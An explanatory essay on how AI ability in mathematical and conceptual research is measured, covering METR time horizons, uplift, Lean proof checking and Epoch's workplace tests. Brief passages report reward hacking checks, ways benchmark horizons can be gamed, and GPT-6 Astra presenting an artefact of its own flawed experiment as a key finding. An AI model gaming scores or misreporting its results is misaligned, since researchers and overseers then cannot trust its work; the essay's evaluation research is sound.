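# Measuring AI on mathematical and conceptual research, and why tests built on coding may miss it

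## What mathematical and conceptual research consist of, and what an evaluation can measure

In an evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers give a system tasks under known conditions and record how well it does. Some evaluations measure how much of a researcher's work a system can do and how much faster the work goes with its help. Interest is greatest in AI research itself, because systems that speed up the development of their successors would leave companies and governments less time to prepare for each new generation. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where an evaluator can describe a task completely and a computer can test the result in seconds. A good deal of other research involves tasks that can't be fully described in advance and results that a computer can't quickly test.

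Conceptual research advances mainly through thinking (choosing questions, framing definitions, building arguments) rather than through running code or experiments. It includes philosophy and parts of AI safety, such as working out what it would mean for a machine to be honest. Among conceptual fields, mathematics has the clearest standards and is where AI has lately made its most visible progress, so it is the natural place to start measuring. How far the results apply to other conceptual work depends on which part of mathematics they come from.

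### From a question to a textbook

Prime numbers give a simple example of the parts of research. There are infinitely many primes, but a list of them shows that they become rarer as the numbers grow. The research starts with finding a question about this pattern. People looked for a formula that gives the next prime, with little success. It was more fruitful to ask roughly how many primes lie below a given number x.

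Then come definitions. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, so that π(100) = 25. "Roughly" needs a meaning too, and here the choice matters. Take x / ln x as an estimate of π(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. At x = 100 the estimate is about 3 too low, and at one million it is more than 6,000 too low, so anyone who measures the error by subtraction will think the estimate is getting worse. But the ratio of the true count to the estimate falls from 1.15 to 1.08. If "roughly" refers to the ratio, a conjecture suggests itself:

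π(x) / (x / ln x) → 1 as x grows without limit.

Carl Friedrich Gauss guessed something close to this in the 1790s, as a teenager with a table of primes. The proof took another century because it needed a theory that didn't exist yet. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to a function of complex numbers, the zeta function, and in 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each used it to prove the conjecture, now called the prime number theorem. Their readers checked the proofs, and much later computers were used for checking too. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts how the company Math Inc. produced a machine-checkable version in September 2025, with people stepping in whenever its AI got stuck. Mathematicians also kept looking for better ways to explain the theorem for decades, and in 1980 Donald Newman found a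 proof that fills only a few pages.

The steps of mathematical research are finding a question, choosing definitions, conjecturing, proving, checking and explaining, though not always in that order. For example, Riemann's theory came after the conjecture it helped to prove.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide the work more coarsely in *First Proof*, for which the eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished research. They list three components: creating and selecting questions, developing theories and definitions, and finding and proving answers. They think most of the important work happens before anyone has a precise statement to prove. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman was able to prove it only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects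 and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how such objects change.

Mohammed Abouzaid was more explicit in an interview, The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*. He said the key step is often to identify the motivating question and the direction from which to approach it, and "this is where mathematical creativity takes place". He added that mathematicians judge a result partly by the questions it raises, so settling a conjecture can disappoint them if it leaves nothing further to ask. Creativity may not be so confined to choosing the question and approach, since a hard proof takes invention too. But *The Social Proof*, an essay drawn from a year of interviews with thirty mathematicians, also describes proving as a small part of the job, alongside searching the literature, translating between notations, talking to colleagues and deciding what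 is worth pursuing. The interviews were informal and nobody logged any hours. Olivier Dudas, in Marseille, said that insights can "marinate" for weeks or months, and an evaluation that lasts an afternoon will miss such insights.

### Proof work, theory building and the rest

Proof work means settling a mathematical statement that someone has already formulated. Theory building means creating the definitions, questions and frameworks that give rise to statements to prove. It draws heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing questions, experiments or lines of attack worth pursuing. First Proof tests only proof work. Lauren Williams, one of its eleven designers, said in the same interview that they chose proof work because it is the most measurable part of mathematical research, and that a model's performance would be much harder to judge if they asked it for a big question or a framework.

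How hard a kind of work is to test depends largely on whether the evaluator can fully specify the task in advance and how much effort it takes to verify the work. Verification means establishing that the work is correct, whether by program, proof checker or expert reading.

| Kind of work | Full specification in advance? | Cheap check of the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, as tests usually pose it | Yes: a description and a set of tests | Yes: run the program |
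| Proof work | Yes: the statement to prove | Often: a machine can do it if the proof is in a formal language and the statement is right; otherwise an expert has to read it |
| Theory building | No: finding the task is part of the work | In part: a machine can check the theorems, but only years of use show whether the definitions were worth having |
| Non-mathematical conceptual work | Rarely | No: experts read the argument, and they may disagree |

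Proof work can often be checked mechanically because of Lean, a formal language and program for checking mathematical proofs. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use. Until recently, people had to translate each proof into a formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI now does the translating, and this year Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

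A successful check establishes that the code proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement anyone had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this at once, but other statements are harder to check. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library still lacks some of the definitions. Someone has to read those lines before a proof of the statement could be trusted as a proof of the conjecture.

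Theory building consists largely of new definitions, so Lean helps with it least. A wholly new definition has no earlier meaning to match, and what matters is whether it was worth making. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it, and that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. If he is right, a test of theory building measures agreement with a community's judgement, which changes over time. His view seems too strong to cover everything a theory does. Riemann's zeta function, for example, was valuable because it made possible the proof of a theorem that nobody managed to prove without it for another fifty years. But such evidence arrives slowly, and an evaluator usually wants an answer within weeks.

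Success at proof work probably overstates what the same AI systems can do in conceptual research where no proof checker exists, because the features that make proof work easy to test also make it easy to train for. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) observes that mathematicians disagree about which mathematics is interesting but broadly agree about what counts as a correct proof, an advantage few other disciplines have. Proofs also need no laboratory, and much of the literature they build on is available digitally. Tao thinks this combination made mathematical problems so amenable to machine learning and led AI companies to prioritize them. Theory building resembles philosophy and conceptual work on AI safety more closely than proof work does, but it is also the part of mathematics with the weakest measurements.

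### Mathematics in December 2026

AI systems now settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which also dates from 1859, limits how far the count of primes can stray from a refined version of the estimate above. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists other results from the same year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in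 algebra. In November, he and Tristan Buckmaster showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down with no outside force acting on the fluid. Tao notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even when people use enormous amounts of computation on them. All the results in this paragraph are proof work, since people had formulated the statements long before.

Checking proofs has meanwhile advanced much further than explaining them. Pagel writes that no human has read the whole Riemann proof, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, prepared with three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further ones and leaves their proofs to the Lean code. Many mathematicians consider this a large omission. Twenty-five winners of the Fields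 Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

Early in 2026 Martin Hairer, another of the First Proof mathematicians, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. The Riemann proof has since provided evidence against his claim about ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities write of new ideas in the proof, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Until someone supplies the missing explanation, it is hard to know whether the proof also contains concepts that other mathematicians will build on.

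### Ability, uplift and acceleration

People who ask how good AI is at research may mean any of three quantities, and a measurement of one is weak evidence about the others.

Evaluators measure what AI does alone by its success on tasks without human help. They report this as a score or as a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. The Riemann proof is not a clean case of AI working alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

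Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's or team's output, or cuts the time for a given output, so measuring it always requires a comparison. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares the two models with each other but doesn't show how either compares with no AI at all. An AI's ability to do a task also doesn't guarantee uplift. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers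 by 20% in early 2025, when AI could already write working code unaided.

Uplift on one step also shrinks when one looks at the whole job. Suppose proving takes a share p of a mathematician's time and AI makes it s times faster. If nothing else changes, the overall uplift is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If p is a quarter and s is ten, the overall speedup is about 1.3, and even instant proofs would raise it only to 1.33. These numbers are invented, and the formula is pessimistic in one respect, since people who can get proofs easily will presumably turn to work that involves more proving. Counts of output call for the same caution. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

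Research acceleration is how many times faster a whole field or company progresses than it did over an earlier reference period. It depends on computing power, money and the number of researchers as well as on uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough guess that staff who worked four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. METR tried to measure acceleration from inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In mathematics, even the unit of progress is in dispute. If the field settled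 ten times as many conjectures but understood few of the proofs, it would have accelerated as measured by conjectures settled, but perhaps not at all by the standard in the medallists' declaration.

### What can spoil a score

Even when an evaluator has chosen the right quantity to measure, a score can mislead because of contamination, which means that the test's questions or answers are in the model's training data or in sources it can look up. A model that proves the prime number theorem today demonstrates very little, because many textbooks contain proofs of it. Contamination can also be harder to detect. *The Social Proof* describes a 2025 episode in which an AI system seemed to have solved open Erdős problems but had found existing solutions in the literature.

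A count of solved problems doesn't give a success rate without the number of problems attempted. A system that proved ten of twelve problems would have the same count as one that proved ten of ten thousand.

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Evaluators then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

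## How evaluations built on software tasks work

METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because scores on ordinary tests are hard to compare. If one model gets 70% on one test and another gets 40% on a different test, the scores don't show which did better. Most tests also saturate too soon to track progress for long. Measuring tasks by how many hours they take people puts a model that can barely tell one type of file from another on the same scale as a model that can write a large program.

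### From a set of tasks to one number

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. It hires skilled people to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who complete it, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. METR then places the AI model in a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands and see the results, and runs the model six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

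Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR summarizes the decline with a logistic curve, which drops from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d)), where d = log₂(H / t)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% time horizon. The number d is how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope b determines how much the chance of success falls with each doubling of the task's length. METR chooses the H and b that best fit the model's results.

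Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so d = 2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so d = −2 and the chance is about 23%.

| Length of task | d | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
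| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | −4 | 8% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. This model's 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models. Its 99% horizon would be 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks.

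A model with a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human is evidently only part of what makes it hard for an AI, so a horizon measured on one mixture of tasks may be a poor guide to another.

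### What the tasks are

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and ranged from a minute to around 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests stock-trading strategies run 30 times faster. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine learning engineering problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

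Kwa and colleagues wanted to measure skills that matter for software engineering and research, since AI systems that can do long projects unaided could also do dangerous things unaided. Software tasks are easy to specify and check. Every task in the suite can be done by typing commands, which suits models that are better with text than with images. METR could also hire people with suitable experience to provide human completion times.

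These conveniences make the tasks tidier than most work. To see how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is some evidence that trends carry over to less tidy work, even if the horizons don't. It is only weak evidence about conceptual research, because even the messiest tasks had a goal set in advance and a program that could score the result.

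### What "length" means

Task length measures difficulty, not the time an AI spends working. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

It is also the time a newcomer would need. The people METR hires are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to make the same small repairs. At those ratios, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's time. The gap could be larger in research, because a mathematician who has spent three years on a problem knows which approaches have failed and why, and much of that is not written down.

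METR also requires that a task can't be split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand. Long attempts at a proof are often similar, because each failure changes what is worth trying next.

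The human times are uncertain. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST tasks succeeded, and METR averages only the successes, so a hard task may look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

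Equal proportional increases in horizon also need not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in horizons may have come from models passing through the two-to-30-minute range.

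### The November 2026 update

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth has since been faster. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results on November 20, 2026, using a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

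Estimates at these lengths can have very wide error bars. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

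The main difficulty is saturation. With the slope from the earlier example, a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon should succeed on 88%. If the suite's 31 long tasks all took eight hours, the two models should solve about 25 and 27 of them. A twofold difference in horizon would then change the score by only two or three tasks, which luck or a faulty task could easily hide.

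With so few tasks, the kind of task also matters. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. It suggests that the model failed because Anthropic had been cautious about training a potentially dangerous skill. If that is right, the failures were weak evidence of how the model handled long tasks in general, but they still lowered its horizon. A company could also raise its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests.

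Choices in the analysis also affect estimates for recent models more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for earlier models.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but calibrating them takes a lot of human time. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, even if nobody failed. Cotra notes that METR already relies more often on guesses of the human time for long tasks. Guessing makes it possible to add longer tasks with little extra work, but it weakens the connection to human work that made the measure attractive.

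The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgement, and two of them are conceptual research or close to it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes both. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are too few to establish how large the gap is across conceptual research, and the first depends on the opinions of a single organization's staff. But the same models were completing software tasks that would take a person days, so the results are evidence against assuming that a model with a long time horizon on software has comparable judgement.

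### Scores and real work

Even within software, passing a test is a lower standard than doing the job. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests determine whether the change solves the problem. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 study that compared the test results with the judgments of project maintainers, who decide whether a change becomes part of the software. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent AI agents. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so it needs to be readable and fit the rest of the project, but tests seldom measure either.

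A stricter standard could drastically change a time horizon. If it halved the success rate of the model in the earlier example at every task length, the chance of success on a one-hour task would fall from 77% to 38%, and the model would have no 50% horizon, because even a perfect score would be cut to 50%. The real effect is probably smaller on very short tasks, where reviewers have less to object to. The study doesn't show that the rejected changes were worthless. METR notes that the agents might do better with human feedback or with more elicitation, meaning more effort to get good work out of them, and human programmers routinely revise their code after review.

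Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch graded the results with a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%.

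Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected each task or sent it back for revision. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran, and an automatic test might well have passed it, but a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

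Newer models had not closed the gap a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two in the title, all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. That result is less surprising because, before the October trial, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first try. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, no model will ever do well on those that remain, however much of Epoch's work AI has taken over. Judging progress therefore requires both the rubric scores and the number of tasks removed.

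*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. Naam estimates METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on other benchmarks and compares them with the task lengths OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison may exaggerate the gap because METR times newcomers, while the companies may count the hours of their own experienced staff. That difference alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18.

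### Mathematics on the same scale

METR has also estimated horizons outside its usual suite. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons in visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were far shorter than both. METR found similar exponential growth across the domains it examined, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

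The mathematics in the comparison consisted of set questions with known answers. Anyone attempting such a question knows that it has an answer and that someone has already found it with existing methods. A program can check the final answer against the known one, and the evaluator can time people who get it right. Software tasks have the same advantages, so the comparison shows that models do about equally well in the two subjects on tasks of this kind, but not that software horizons are a fair guide to mathematical research.

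Questions of this form also suit training, as Tao observed of mathematics. They particularly suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for correct answers. Epoch AI found signs on three measures that AI progress had sped up, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. Easy checking can't fully explain the differences between domains, because a program can often check the outcome of visual computer use too. The differences presumably also arise because models are better with text than with images.

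Even mathematics and software scores match only loosely, so the model that leads in software may not lead in mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares the mathematics and software versions of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

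Placing research mathematics on METR's scale would require knowing how long people take to solve research problems, and no such times exist for open problems. METR averages the working times of people who succeed at a task. No person succeeded with Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which stood from 1946 until this year, so those eighty years aren't the task's length in METR's sense. The hours that mathematicians spent without success suggest that the task was long, but they don't show whether an expert with the right idea would have needed another month or another decade. Theory building fits the method even less well, because it doesn't start with a set task that two people could both attempt.

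## Why conceptual work is harder to test than code

Several claims support the view that conceptual research is harder to test than software. Recent progress in mathematics counts against some of them for proofs, but much less for theory building or subjects like philosophy.

### Checking the result

Tests can check code automatically, while many conceptual results need an expert's judgement. Proofs are an exception, and checking them may even be more reliable than testing code. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, whereas software tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If the formal statement is right, a verified proof is better established than most working code.

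Machines can't yet check all of mathematics. Epoch AI was planning a set of open problems whose answers an ordinary program could check when it interviewed Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, around the turn of 2025–26. Litt said that some areas of algebraic geometry have no such problems. In other areas, the interesting questions often ask for an infinite series of constructions, and a program may be able to check only the first few. Evaluators could require a formal proof with each answer, but someone would have to write the verification code for every question.

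When a machine can't check the work, an expert has to read it, and AI has made that slower. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers posted in September and October that had the Hodge conjecture in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style persuaded him that language models had written them. He used to recognize such a paper in about ten seconds, but these took him a few minutes because the writing looked reasonable. At a few minutes each, checking the thousands of arguments an evaluation produces would take a lot of expert time.

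### Stating the task

An evaluator has to tell the AI what to do, but working out what to do is often the research. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career as a mathematician. He considers Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint his second-best result, although the exact statement was easy to write down and the proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. One of the definitions later helped him settle a classical problem in his field. An evaluator who gave an AI the definitions and asked it to prove the theorem would test only the part Bessis found easy.

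Bessis adds that research isn't always like this, and the example rests on his own memory of what was hard. But the people who write test questions create a similar bias. Litt points out that they are busy and tend to write problems they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough.

An evaluator could instead let the AI choose its own question and judge the resulting idea later. Litt suggested waiting five years and counting the new results people had proved with it. The polynomial method, which came out of a proof about finite fields, would score very well because so much later work has used it. Experts could judge an idea much sooner, but they would have to predict whether it will be fruitful, and such predictions are often wrong.

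### Timing the work

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, which means little if an insight can take a minute or ten years. Suppose that an insight is equally likely to come in any hour of work and takes 100 hours on average. About 10% of mathematicians would have it within 11 hours, and another 10% would still lack it after 230 hours. If an evaluator gave each mathematician eight hours, about 8% would succeed, and the geometric mean of the successful times would be about three hours. METR's method averages only successful attempts, so it would record this as a three-hour task even though the insight takes 100 hours on average.

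Calendar time is no better. Litt came across one problem in a talk in 2016, made little progress, kept it in the back of his mind and solved it in 2024. His solution used an ingredient that other people didn't discover until 2023. Working time also depends on who does the work. The best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Litt thinks many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would fiddle around and lack a contestant's motivation.

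Litt also gives the best argument for using human time as a measure. He rarely solves a problem through a brilliant idea alone, and usually has to spend months immersed in it first. This suggests that insights aren't as random as in the example above and that task length measures something real. He told Epoch that the biggest obstacle to AI doing good mathematical research, as in other work, was that models couldn't do anything that takes a person six months. Once they could do software tasks of that length, he wouldn't be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematics too.

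By November 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, but AI had already settled problems that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. Those problems would almost certainly have taken a person far longer than a week, so anyone who predicted progress in proof work from the length of software tasks that models could complete would have underestimated it.

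### Averaging the scores

An average score gives every task the same weight, but a few results account for much of the value of research. If nine of ten problems are worth one unit each and the tenth is worth 91, an AI that solves only the nine minor problems scores 90% but produces 9% of the value. It outranks an AI that scores 10% by solving only the tenth problem, which produces the other 91%. An evaluator can't easily correct for this by weighting the problems, because their value may not be clear for years.

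A low success rate can still be very useful if failures are cheap to discard. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of success at each attempt and makes 300 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Suppose a model makes 300 attempts at a problem and 1% of them succeed. Lean can reject the failures if the attempts are proofs, but if they are philosophical arguments, someone has to read all 300. If that reader wrongly accepts just 2% of the bad arguments, about six of them will survive alongside the three good ones. The same success rate would therefore be valuable in mathematics but of doubtful use in philosophy. Attempts aren't fully independent in either field, since a model may fail at the same point every time.

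Average performance may matter more than the first example suggests, because major results often grow out of routine work. Litt argues that the most famous mathematicians' theories depend on many other people working through examples and noticing patterns. Trying the first obvious idea for a construction could take him several days, so he often didn't bother. An AI that did this quickly could help a lot, even if it were less capable than a typical professional. A score on minor problems measures this kind of help, although it can't show whether the help will lead to anything important.

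### What models practise

Companies can train models most easily on tasks where rewards take little effort to produce, as in coding. A coding score may therefore overstate how well the same model does at work it has had less chance to practise. In the second half of 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jacob Hilton made a forecast on similar grounds in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He observed that researchers have built superhuman AI with relatively little effort where a machine can easily supply the training signal, as in board games and video games. A machine can supply such a signal in mathematics too. He thought two more things, both seemingly within reach, would be enough to take AI past human ability in mathematics, given sufficient scale: automatically generating varied problems at finely graded levels of difficulty, and reliably translating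 ordinary mathematical writing into formal language.

Hilton thought AI could plausibly become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years, meaning that it could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years. The same AI might remain worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years, because feedback on such work is often slow, expensive or vague, and companies might need years to collect enough of it. He left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which could shorten this gap considerably.

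On this argument, the important distinction is how easy the work is to check. Coding scores may then be a fair guide to proof work but a poor one to theory building, although both are mathematics.

Even a mathematics test may measure something other than what its designers intended. Epoch rated the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult questions with checkable answers, for the background knowledge, execution and creativity they demand. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model from 2025, did worse on problems that demanded more background or execution, but the creativity rating made no difference. Litt's explanation is that a person who doesn't know a useful intermediate result has to realize it might exist and then prove it, whereas a model that has learned the result from the literature can use it directly. He thought a person who scored as well as the models would probably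 be a very successful researcher, but the models at the time were not. The ratings may also have been a poor measure of creativity, or the need for creativity may have been less of an obstacle for the models than it is for people.

The main objection is that skills can transfer. A reader who replied to Hilton guessed that the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad had learned to check informal proofs without translating them into a formal language. If so, the skill might extend to other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that formal translation probably hadn't driven those results, but he suspected that training still relied on known answers, which aren't available once AI moves on to problems people haven't solved. How much transfers to harder-to-check work is an empirical question, and coding scores don't measure it.

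### Proof work and its sceptics

AI has improved at proof work sooner than we would expect if "conceptual" simply meant "hard for AI". In March 2025 Litt, one of the better-informed sceptics, gave the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers on its own at the level of the best few published in 2025, for about what it costs to employ a mathematician. In the Epoch interview he still put the chance that AI would manage this at 25% or slightly more. He also predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, on its own in the next ten years. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

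He conceded in August, more than three years early. No AI-written paper had yet met the terms, but he expected one very soon. The Riemann proof followed in November. An expert had guided Claude for months, so Litt's prediction about the Millennium problems hasn't strictly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold.

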